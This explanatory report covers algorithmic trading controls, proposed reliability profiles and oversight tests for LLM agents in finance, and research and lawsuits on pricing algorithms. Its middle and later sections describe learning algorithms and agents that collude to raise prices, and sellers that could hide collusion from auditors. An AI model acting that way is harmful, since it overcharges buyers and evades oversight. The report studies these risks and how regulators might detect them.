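| Conformance test | Check, before deployment or a material update, that the algorithm works with the exchange's systems | None, because the new code worked |
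| Review of changes | Have a designated person review a material change before the firm makes it | Uncertain, because the error happened during installation |
| Stress test | Run the systems each year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months | Could have exposed the slow monitoring screen |
| Limits on single orders | Block orders with an abnormal price, value or size | Little, because the average trade was only about 100 shares |
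| Execution throttle | Disable a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | Would probably have stopped Power Peg early |
| Real-time alerts | Alert staff within five seconds of unexpected trading | Much better than e-mails, but Knight averaged about 7,400 trades every five seconds |

The throttle looks most useful because it requires neither a correct diagnosis nor a quick human reaction. The tests look weaker. RTS 6 requires firms to test for unintended behaviour in an environment separate from their trading environment, which is sensible because a faulty test should not reach a real exchange. But Knight's engineers would presumably have put the correct code on a test server, and a test there cannot reveal that the live system is running something different.

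The firm still assesses itself, as Knight did. Once a year, it must assess its algorithms, governance and continuity plans and write a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, check the report, and senior managers approve it.

RTS 6 also requires firms to ensure that an algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions". This goal concerns the whole market, but the firm has to test for it without its rivals' programs. Even the fund's selling program in the Flash Crash could have passed tests on past prices.

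In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a non-binding briefing for national supervisors, whose practices had diverged on matters such as testing and pre-trade controls (ESMA, 2026). RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but according to the law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessments. Another law firm, Linklaters, highlights in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* the risk that many small changes add up to an untested material change in a model's output. A firm could therefore follow the rule on material updates every time and still end up with an untested system.

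### What a kill switch can stop

The "kill functionality" in RTS 6 is the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders, which is narrower than a full kill switch. This alone would have done little for Knight, because Power Peg would have replaced the cancelled orders with new ones, and cancelling an order does not reverse a completed trade. RTS 6 therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing any remaining positions.

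A firm must know which program sent each order to stop one program without stopping everything, and RTS 6 requires firms to be able to find out. Knight's account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they were coming from.

Someone also has to decide to use the switch. Disconnecting a system that serves customers is expensive, and an engineer who believes the fix is two minutes away will be tempted to wait. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect. Some strategies in one of its trading groups did shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, so Knight knew how to build the automatic shutdown that the router lacked.

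Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. A firm can plan for this if it is the only one leaving the market. If many firms used their kill switches in the same minute, offers to buy could disappear much as they did on 6 May 2010, and no single firm can test for that.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

LLM agents make it harder to know what a firm is running. A vendor can update the model, an employee can connect a new tool, and the agent may respond differently to the same request. In April 2026 the US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each deployed agent to help fill this gap. Hsu previously led the agency that supervises US national banks, and the project comes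 from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks.

The profile first identifies the deployment. It records the model and its version, the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its actions) with its policy settings, and the tools and credentials the agent can use. It also records the operating environment, including where the model is hosted, the accountable owner, and when this configuration was in force. By this standard, Knight's eight servers were two deployments, and a profile describing all eight as identical would have been false.

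The scope of the claim is

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

T is how much the agent does without a person, on a scale from 0 (it only reads or suggests) to 4 (it acts without prior approval, within limits that software enforces). O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it, such as spending caps and a tested kill switch. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank's agent for sorting out problem payments. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but it may not move money or contact customers, and a person approves every material action.

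The institution has to back up each part of its claim. If it states that a person approves every material action, the assessor looks at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Assessors can also insert wrong but harmless proposals, blocked before they take effect, to see whether reviewers notice. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent gets a higher autonomy rating than its settings imply. Knight's unread e-mails support this approach, because a control doesn't work if staff ignore it.

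In other tests, assessors run the agent repeatedly through normal work, tool failures, conflicting instructions and attempts to make it break its rules. They record how often it succeeds, how consistent it is, how often it attempts forbidden actions and whether the controls block them, whether it notices that it has left its permitted setting, and how quickly it returns to a safe state. They give no overall score, and an agent that fails any mandatory condition gets no profile, however well it does otherwise.

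The evidence comes in three levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. The headline level is the lowest level of evidence for the agent's autonomy, setting, actions and controls, so an agent with Level 3 evidence for its permitted actions but only Level 1 evidence for its controls has a Level 1 profile. Knight's reviews resembled Level 1 in many ways. Level 2 tests would not have added much unless they included a malfunctioning router.

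If an agent can delegate work to others, the profile must also record how the agents are connected and communicate, who may delegate what, how credentials pass between them, and what a second agent may do on the first one's behalf. One agent might retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, together completing an action that none could complete alone. Spera formalised this problem of combined abilities, and Hsu and colleagues respond to it by testing the agents as one system. They also list controls for the connections, including message checks, separate credentials and limits on how far a failure can spread.

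A profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that end it sooner. In both of the paper's worked examples, it lasts one month or until any material change to the model, tools or controls. A new setting, a more consequential kind of action, a new owner or a new path of delegation would ordinarily void it too. The claim also stops applying whenever the agent operates outside its stated limits. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still drift between checks, and they leave open which changes require a full retest and which a partial one. That choice will largely determine the cost of testing, since a firm that updates its agents every week cannot pay for a full independent test each time.

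The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has yet shown that profiles predict failures. The plan is to start with a shared vocabulary and simple profiles of real deployments, and to stop if they prove too expensive or do not help anyone make decisions.

### Does operational risk arise in the deployment?

Hsu and colleagues attach the profile to the deployment "because that is where operational risk arises and is actionable". Knight fits this description well. The new code was harmless on seven servers, the danger came from the installation, and Knight could have added every control that the SEC found missing. However, this fit is unsurprising because the case was a failed installation.

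Some faults begin upstream of the deployment, in the platform or model that agents share. Many banks now build agents on shared internal platforms, and BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one. Hsu and colleagues note that if the platform gives every agent overly broad credentials, all the agents have the fault at once, but it doesn't appear in any of their individual profiles. They therefore propose a separate profile for the platform. If the claim in that profile fails, every profile that depends on it becomes void. A model that several rival banks rent from the same vendor raises a similar problem, except that each bank can limit only what its own agent does, and only the vendor can repair the model. It therefore seems safer to claim that risk is actionable at the level of the deployment than that it arises there.

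It can also be unclear whose deployment it is. Law360 reports in *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* that Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman about AI agents that trade through retail brokerages, partly out of concern about the accountability of AI developers. If a customer connects a personal agent to a brokerage account, the customer chooses the goal, the developer supplies the model, and the broker controls access to the market. The market access rule at least gives a broker control of the last set of limits. For trading firms, RTS 6 is clear that a firm remains fully responsible for its obligations when it buys software from a supplier.

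The kettle sellers are a harder case. Each shop could produce an honest profile of its pricing agent, including a tested kill switch, and the agent could still help raise the price to €25. The first shop's profile also might not lapse when its rival switched on the same agent, because the first shop's own configuration would not have changed.

A shop could state in its profile that the claim holds only while rivals do not copy its price increases. The agent would then need to detect copying, perhaps by varying its price at random and watching how the rival responds. This would help, but it would rely on the shop to voluntarily report an arrangement that makes it money.

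The rules for delegation do not solve this either. They depend on somebody being able to list the agents and their connections, which is realistic inside a bank or between firms with a contract. But rival agents may be connected only by the prices they can all see. Even if every shop published its profile, buyers would learn only that each agent stays within its permissions, which allow it to charge €25 for a kettle.

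A supervisor that collected profiles from many firms could still use them to count how many agents run on the same model version. This would identify firms whose agents might make the same mistakes at the same time, though someone would have to run the agents to find out whether they do.

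## Self-learning pricing algorithms and the attempt to audit one seller at a time

The kettle agents raised prices because their programmer had given them a rule for copying a rival's increases, and anyone who read the code could find it. A self-learning algorithm contains no such rule. It learns what to charge by trial and error, so someone reading the code can see how it learns but not what it will charge. Economists have mostly studied a simple kind called Q-learning. Partly in response to their experiments, computer scientists have designed an audit that a regulator could apply to one seller at a time.

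### How a Q-learning algorithm chooses a price

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table in which each row stands for a situation, such as the prices both sellers charged in the last period, and each column for a price the algorithm could charge next. The number in each cell, called Q, is the algorithm's estimate of its total profit if it charges that price now and the prices with the highest Q afterwards, with later profits counting for less. Most of the time, the algorithm charges the price with the highest Q in the current row. Otherwise it explores by charging a random price, because it cannot learn about prices it never tries.

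After each period, it updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row)

The learning rate, α, is the weight given to new information. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one euro of profit in the next period.

Take a kettle shop with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Earning €200 a day forever is worth 200 / (1 − 0.95) = €4,000, so suppose every cell starts at 4,000. Both shops charged €20 yesterday. Today the agent tries €21 while its rival stays at €20, and it makes €198. The cell becomes

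0.85 × 4,000 + 0.15 × (198 + 0.95 × 4,000) = 3,999.70.

The agent now rates €21 slightly below €20. But if the rival had also tried €21 that day, the agent would have made €209 and the cell would have risen to 4,001.35. What each algorithm learns depends on what the other does, which changes as the other learns. Given enough exploration, Q-learning reliably finds the best policy for a single agent whose surroundings follow fixed rules, but it has no such general guarantee when two agents learn at once.

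### Two learning algorithms in one market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made two Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each firm's product costs 1 to make. In every period, both firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and firm 1 sells

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

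As firm 1 raises its price, some of its buyers switch to firm 2 and others buy nothing. The competitive price is about 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.925.

Each algorithm's memory covers only the last period's prices, so its table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. It charges random prices at first and does so less and less often over time. A session ends when the highest-valued price has stayed the same in every row of both tables for 100,000 periods. Each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions.

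Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm after learning, π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. Competition gives Δ = 0 and a perfect cartel gives Δ = 1. If both firms charge 1.78, one of the more common outcomes, the demand formula gives

Δ = (0.3230 − 0.2230) / (0.3375 − 0.2230) = 0.87.

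At 1.78, the price has risen only about two thirds of the way to the monopoly price. The firms still get most of the possible gain, because profit levels off near its peak.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. The gain was 85% in the combination they studied most closely, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Nobody had programmed the algorithms to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

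High prices largely disappeared when the algorithms had no memory, and the gain was only 16% when the discount factor δ was 0.35. Economic theory predicts both results if retaliation keeps prices high, because firms can't retaliate against a price cut they don't remember, and the threat of retaliation won't deter a firm that cares little about the future.

Calvano and colleagues then tested directly for retaliation. They took pairs of algorithms that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price. When prices started at 1.78, this response was typically a 13% cut, to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and from 1.78 it typically cost the firm 3–4% of its discounted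 profits. After a small forced cut, both algorithms cut their prices further, which is hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that rivals sustain through rewards and punishments of this kind. Buyers pay the same high prices whether or not punishment sustains them, but the right remedy may depend on whether it does.

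### Objections to the experiment

With typical settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if a shop changes its price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues answer the objection that this is too slow by arguing that prices start rising long before learning ends, and that firms can train their algorithms in simulation first. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) answers it more directly with evidence from the same simplified market, where more advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster, each playing a best response to the other, although only in a subset of runs.

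It's also unclear how many real sellers use self-learning pricing algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Economists have linked pricing software to higher margins at German petrol stations, but firms rarely disclose how their software works.

Results also depend heavily on the design. The same paper cites work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning algorithms that explored enough did not collude. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that high prices also give way to competitive ones if exploration favours low prices, though its own results suggest that sellers with unequal pricing technology may collude more. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that when sellers change prices at different times, the outcome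 depends strongly on what information the algorithms use to set their prices. These findings count against treating Q-learning as collusive in general. Certifying algorithms by type is also hard, since a firm could make a harmless algorithm harmful by changing a setting.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) challenge the idea that the algorithms punish each other. They trained 1,024 pairs, stopped their learning, and reproduced the price war that follows when one algorithm is forced to cut its price. Then they forced one algorithm to raise its price instead, and in 960 pairs the rival cut its price just as it had after the forced cut. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from every starting position, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

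Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the most profitable plan against each frozen rival, whereas the original test tried only a one-period price cut. The best plan increased profits by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because neither algorithm ever tries the profitable deviation, rather than because retaliation makes it unprofitable.

The 17.5% is their strongest evidence because, as they acknowledge, a genuine punishment scheme could also react to price increases. But it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding, which they do not dispute, that in about half the sessions each algorithm was playing a best response to the other. In their own population, at least one algorithm had a profitable deviation in all but one pair in 1,024. Their main training procedure differed somewhat from the original, with a fixed two million periods and regular restarts, but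 they repeated their tests on five pairs trained the original way.

Their most important test for an assessor paired frozen algorithms from different sessions. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop, but they let the new pairs keep learning, and the pairs regained most of what they had lost in less than a tenth of the original training time. Because the high price depends on the particular pair, a laboratory that tested one of these algorithms against an unfamiliar rival might see nearly competitive prices, even if the algorithm had been overcharging for months alongside its usual rival.

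The dispute affects remedies. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still treats the learned behaviour as a punishment scheme and proposes to detect and dismantle it, which could fail if there is no such scheme. And even if Q-learning is a special case, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that a much simpler method also leads to high prices. Sellers fit a wrong model of demand to their data, then charge whatever price looks best. They experiment independently and punish nobody, but their prices become correlated and rise, so an authority that looked only for punishment would miss this.

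### Auditing a seller by its regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and his co-authors Long and Zhang propose auditing a pricing algorithm by examining the log of prices and sales it produces in the live market. This audit doesn't require knowing how the algorithm works. They object to reading source code because a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, and to laboratory tests because nobody can try every input and a seller could hide collusion from the testers, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

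The audit measures regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed exactly as they were. If a seller with unit cost c would have sold x_t(p) units in round t at price p, its profit in that round would have been

u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p).

External regret compares the seller's actual profit with what it would have earned from the best single price, charged in every round. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is stricter. It lets the auditor replace each price the seller used with a different one, so that every €25 becomes €21, say, while every €18 stays as it is. Write σ for such a list of replacements. Over T rounds, calibrated regret is

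R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

The kettle market shows what this catches. Suppose both shops always charge the same price.

| Price at both shops | Daily profit per shop | Best profit if the rival's price stayed the same | Regret per day | Profit gain, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €200 | €200 | €0 | 0% |
| €21 | €209 | €210 | €1 | 36% |
| €22 | €216 | €220 | €4 | 64% |
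| €23 | €221 | €231 | €10 | 84% |
| €25 | €225 | €253 | €28 | 100% |

When both shops charged €25, each could have made €28 more a day by cutting its price to €21. Neither did, because its rival would have cut its price too. The audit doesn't count rivals' later responses, so a seller passes only if it sets prices as though each round were the last.

This may sound perverse, because thinking ahead is normally good business. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Breyer doubted that a court could enforce an order to ignore rivals' probable responses when setting prices. The audit gives a possible answer, because it turns that order into something an authority can measure. It also asks nothing impossible. Algorithms exist whose average calibrated regret shrinks towards zero whatever the rivals do, whereas, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes, nobody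 can generally expect algorithms to reach a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time. (In a Nash equilibrium, no seller can gain by changing its strategy alone.)

Calibrated regret is stricter than external regret because it also measures what a seller could have gained by changing one of its prices and keeping the rest. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognise buyers who place a low value on both sellers' goods. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all buyers would have earned more, so its external regret is zero or less. But it would have earned more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and keeping the 0.30, so its calibrated regret is positive.

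### Estimating regret from one seller's log

The auditor knows what the seller sold at the price it charged but not what it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the algorithm choose prices at random with known probabilities and record the probabilities. To estimate a round's sales at a given price, the auditor divides the actual sales by the probability of that price if the seller charged it, and uses zero if the seller charged a different price.

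Suppose a kettle shop charges €25 on 90% of days and €21 on 10%, while its rival stays at €25. The shop sells 23 kettles on each €21 day, which the auditor records as 23 / 0.1 = 230. The auditor records zero for every other day, so the average across all days is 23, the correct figure for daily sales at €21. This requires no data from the rival and no theory of demand. An LLM agent could also be audited this way if its owner added a small amount of random pricing, though that would cost some profit.

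The original audit required sellers to charge every possible price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement because a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. If a seller never charged a price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did charge. This overstates the seller's regret for those prices, so a seller can't pass the audit by hiding information.

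The audit needs a great deal of data. The number of rounds sufficient for a reliable result is

T = 2 ln(2k²/ε) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest, r is the regret the authority will tolerate, m is the lowest probability of any price in use, and ε is the chance of a wrong result. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerance of 0.05, a minimum probability of 1% and a 5% chance of error, T is about 6.8 billion. This is a worst-case guarantee, and less data may often be enough. But Hartline and colleagues accept that their method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. A kettle shop that changes its price once a day would never finish.

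Authorities would also need access to the logs. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes a trade-off between an authority's ability to detect collusion and firms' interest in keeping their data and algorithms confidential.

### What a pass proves

If a seller passes, the auditor can be confident that its regret over the logged period was less than twice the tolerance for at least one unit cost that the auditor considers plausible. Letting a seller pass on any plausible cost is a serious weakness. A shop whose kettles cost €17.50 would be right to charge €25 against a rival at €25. If the auditor cannot rule out a cost of €17.50, both kettle shops pass at the full cartel price, even though their kettles actually cost €10.

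Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with Q-learning. The algorithms settled on prices of about 0.60 and 0.65, while even the most profitable equilibrium had prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor thought a cost of 0.3 was plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating costs in each market, so the auditor can't rely on the log alone.

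A pass also applies only to one run of the software. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between a competitive algorithm and a collusive one would pass if it happened to run the competitive one, and Hartline and colleagues accept this. The audit is therefore closer to inspecting the record of one seller's deployment than to certifying an algorithm in a laboratory.

Failing the audit does not prove collusion either, since a seller that prices badly also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues are willing to fail such sellers because good algorithms are readily available.

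### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows why it would not be enough for an authority to certify only some of the sellers or to ban algorithms that threaten their rivals.

In the simplest market, two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer, who will pay up to 1 and buys from whichever is cheaper. With prices in steps of 0.01, competition would push the price down to 0.02 or less. One seller uses an algorithm that guarantees vanishing regret. The other commits to drawing its price from the same probabilities in every round, whatever its rival does, so it can't threaten its rival.

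Suppose the lottery makes every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the learning seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. It therefore learns to charge about 0.50, which wins it half of the sales and earns it 0.25 on average. The lottery seller wins the other half at an average price of 0.25 and earns 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, although neither seller has threatened anyone.

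A better lottery raises the price further. In this lottery, the chance of drawing a price above p is v/p for every p between v and 1, and the remaining probability is on 1 itself. The learning seller then earns p × v/p = v whatever it charges in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the lottery makes that seller charge almost 1. The lottery seller earns v × ln(1/v), which is highest when v is 1/e, or about 0.37. At that value of v, each seller earns about 0.37 and the buyer pays about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same values numerically in markets with up to 200 price levels.

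If the learning seller has vanishing calibrated regret, neither seller can do noticeably better by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats. This undermines the common view among economists that prices above the competitive level require either threats or a failure to maximise profit.

The regret audit can still detect this arrangement, as Hartline and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, because the lottery seller fails it even though the learning seller passes. The learning seller charges about 0.98 in nearly every round, so the lottery seller could have charged 0.97 and earned 0.97 instead of 0.37. In practice, the learning seller would soon have undercut that price. But the audit holds the rival's prices fixed, so the lottery seller's regret is about 0.60 per round. The audit therefore still works in this case as long as it covers both sellers.

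### When certified sellers make a competitive market

Certified sellers imply a competitive market if every seller has zero calibrated regret over the same rounds, measured at its true cost. Zero calibrated regret means that a seller could not have increased its average profit by replacing any one of its prices, given what its rivals actually charged. When this is true of every seller, their prices by definition form a correlated equilibrium of the one-round pricing game, in which no seller, knowing its own price and what its rivals tend to charge alongside it, could gain on average by charging something else.

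In the kettle market, every correlated equilibrium is competitive. Suppose both shops charge whole euros between €10 and €25. If its rival charges €q on average, a shop's best price is the whole number nearest to 15 + q/4. Since q is at most 25, neither shop can have zero regret if it ever charges more than €21. But then q is at most 21, so neither can charge more than €20. The same reasoning from below rules out prices under €17, then €19, then €20, so two shops with zero regret must both charge €20.

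*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) proves that when two sellers offer identical goods and buyers always choose the cheaper seller, every correlated equilibrium keeps both prices within two price steps of cost. Competitive prices can be well above cost when buyers don't treat the sellers as interchangeable, which is why the kettle shops pass while charging €20 for a kettle that costs them €10.

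The inference fails if any seller is exempt. For example, if the lottery seller were exempt, a certificate for the learning seller would be accurate, but the buyer would still pay 0.74. Certifying most of the sellers in a market therefore does not necessarily bring it close to being competitive.

The audit can also fail if the authority tests only external regret. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller steers another into high prices for a substantial share of the rounds, and both end up with vanishing external regret. This weaker test is enough for some pairs of algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, in the market with a single buyer, prices become competitive if both sellers use common algorithms that favour the prices with the best average record so far. But an authority could rely on that result only if it knew which algorithms both sellers were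 using, and auditing the logs was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

If an audit uses false costs, its logic still holds, but for a different market. If both kettle shops pass the audit on the assumption that a kettle costs them €17.50, the authority has shown only that €25 would be a competitive price in a market where that was the shops' real cost.

A subtler problem is that any real audit must tolerate some regret. As prices rise above the competitive level, regret grows slowly at first, while the gain from collusion grows quickly. A tolerance of €4 a day is only 2% of a kettle shop's competitive profit, but it would allow both shops to charge €22 and keep 64% of the gain from a perfect cartel. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) gives a related result for sellers who coordinate while each one's prices look normal on their own. A test that compares one seller's prices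 with a competitive benchmark flags them no more often than it flags honest sellers. A regret audit lenient enough to pass an honest but noisy market also passes these sellers.

If one shop passes on its spring log and the other on its summer log, the two results cannot be combined, because each describes a response to prices that the rival may no longer charge. An authority would first have to decide which sellers belong to the market, then audit all of them over the same period and repeat the audits as the algorithms change.

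## Pricing software in use: German petrol stations and American apartments

Some of the best evidence on pricing software in real markets comes from German petrol stations, where researchers used price data to infer which stations had adopted it. In the American apartment market, lawsuits have revealed who supplied the software and much of how it worked.

### Working out who had adopted the software

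Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public body. The authorities were worried about tacit collusion and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest petrol nearby. But the same data gives pricing software every rival's price almost immediately.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. This software learns from past prices and sales, and its developers say most users let it run without human intervention. Harrington (2024) reports that a program from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted there. No public list identified the stations that used any of these programs.

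The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, a method that two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other.

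About 20% of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017. That timing is reassuring because suppliers were promoting the software then. But the method must misclassify some stations, since a new manager could also change several pricing habits at once.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could be misleading, because better-run stations may be more likely to buy the software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. The estimates could still be misleading if a brand raised its margins for some other reason at the same time. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also predicted adoption from local broadband quality and estimated similar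 but somewhat larger effects.

### One adopter or two

In the final version of the paper, adoption increased a station's margin (its retail price minus the wholesale price) by about 15% on average, with large differences between markets. The 2021 version gives the changes in euro cents per litre and treats each postcode as a market.

| Stations in the market | Which stations adopted | Change in average margin |
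|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No statistically significant change |
| Two or more | The station measured, whatever its rivals did | Up 0.9 cents |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents, or about 38% |

The published paper extends the result to markets with three stations, where margins also rose only if all three adopted. The size of the increase is less certain than the pattern. Clark and Ershov estimate almost 40% when every station in a market of two or three adopts, while an announcement of a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives 30%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives 28% for duopolies, from a 2020 draft.

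The stations without local rivals help to rule out the innocent explanation that the software raised margins mainly by predicting demand better. If it had, margins should have risen at these stations too. They did not, and in the 2021 version of the paper the highest prices at these stations fell.

A before-and-after study of one adopter would have missed the effect in duopolies. Suppose two stations each have a margin of 8.4 cents a litre. Station A adopts the software in January 2017, and an assessor who compares the six months before with the six months after finds 8.4 cents in both. Station B adopts in January 2018, and its assessor finds no change either. But Assad and colleagues found that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. By 2020, both stations might have a margin of 11.6 cents, even though both assessors had concluded that the software was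 harmless.

Comparing station A with station B would not help, because their margins rise together. The assessor needs to compare whole markets in which neither, one or both stations have adopted pricing software, and to follow them long enough for any rise in margins to appear.

The year's delay suggests that the algorithms were learning to collude, as does the stations' behaviour after both had adopted the software. A station became more likely to immediately answer a rival's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also undercut its rival less often. The researchers infer that the algorithms had learned that undercutting is unprofitable when the rival always follows.

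This evidence about behaviour is weaker than the evidence about margins. Stations were classed as adopters partly because they responded faster to rivals, so the method produces part of the result, although it does not explain why they responded faster only to price cuts. Competitive firms also match price cuts, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the petrol brands or software firms.

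They also don't know whether the stations in a market used the same program. If the stations did, an authority could deal with one supplier. If different programs had learned to respond to each other, changing one might not be enough. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol stations' pricing software, which would be a cheap way to find out.

### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US supplier of software for setting apartment rents. Its recommendations relied on information that landlords would not normally share with each other. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), this included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and whether tenants accepted them, and occupancy forecasts. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, collected this data from landlords' property management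 software. A third, Lease Rent Options, used data that landlords entered themselves.

The software worked in two stages. In the first, RealPage trained models on data from many landlords. One of AIRM's models predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted how likely an existing tenant was to renew. In the second stage, the software combined these predictions with data about a particular building and recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments). It also used competitors' private data here.

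Rules called guardrails could then change the result. One limited how far a recommendation could move from the previous day's. Another raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. Landlords could also switch on a feature that automatically accepted recommendations within set limits.

The private data matters because a landlord's advertised rent may not be what tenants pay. Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment at $2,000 a month but quietly gives a new tenant the first month free, so the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month over the first year. Rivals who see only the advertisement may not notice the discount, which makes it a good way to compete. If the signed lease goes into a system that also advises those rivals, the discount can affect their rents, and the landlord has less to gain from offering it.

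### The allegations and the effect on rents

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers to the case in January 2025. They made three main allegations: that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, that by agreeing to use AIRM or YieldStar as RealPage had designed them, landlords had also agreed to align how they set rents, and that RealPage had used its data to monopolise, or try to monopolise, the market for this kind of software.

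The government argued that the guardrails tended to push rents above the competitive level, and that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align prices. It quoted their phrase "a rising tide rises all ships". It also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings, so part of the case concerned ordinary conversations between competitors.

RealPage denied wrongdoing. It argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and accepted fewer than half of those for new leases, that the software often recommended lower rents, and that rents were high because there were too few homes. The acceptance rate is relevant, but it doesn't settle whether the software raised rents. A landlord who would have charged $2,000 without the software might change a recommended rent of $2,100 to $2,080. That counts as a rejection, but the rent is still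 $80 higher than it would have been.

Economists' estimates of the effect on rents differ widely. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings whose managers had adopted pricing software with those whose managers had not. Adopters raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, which supports RealPage's claim that the software responds to the market. But where more landlords used the software, rents were higher, even in some buildings that did not use it. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost at $70 a month, and the total for all affected renters in 2023 at about $3.8 billion.

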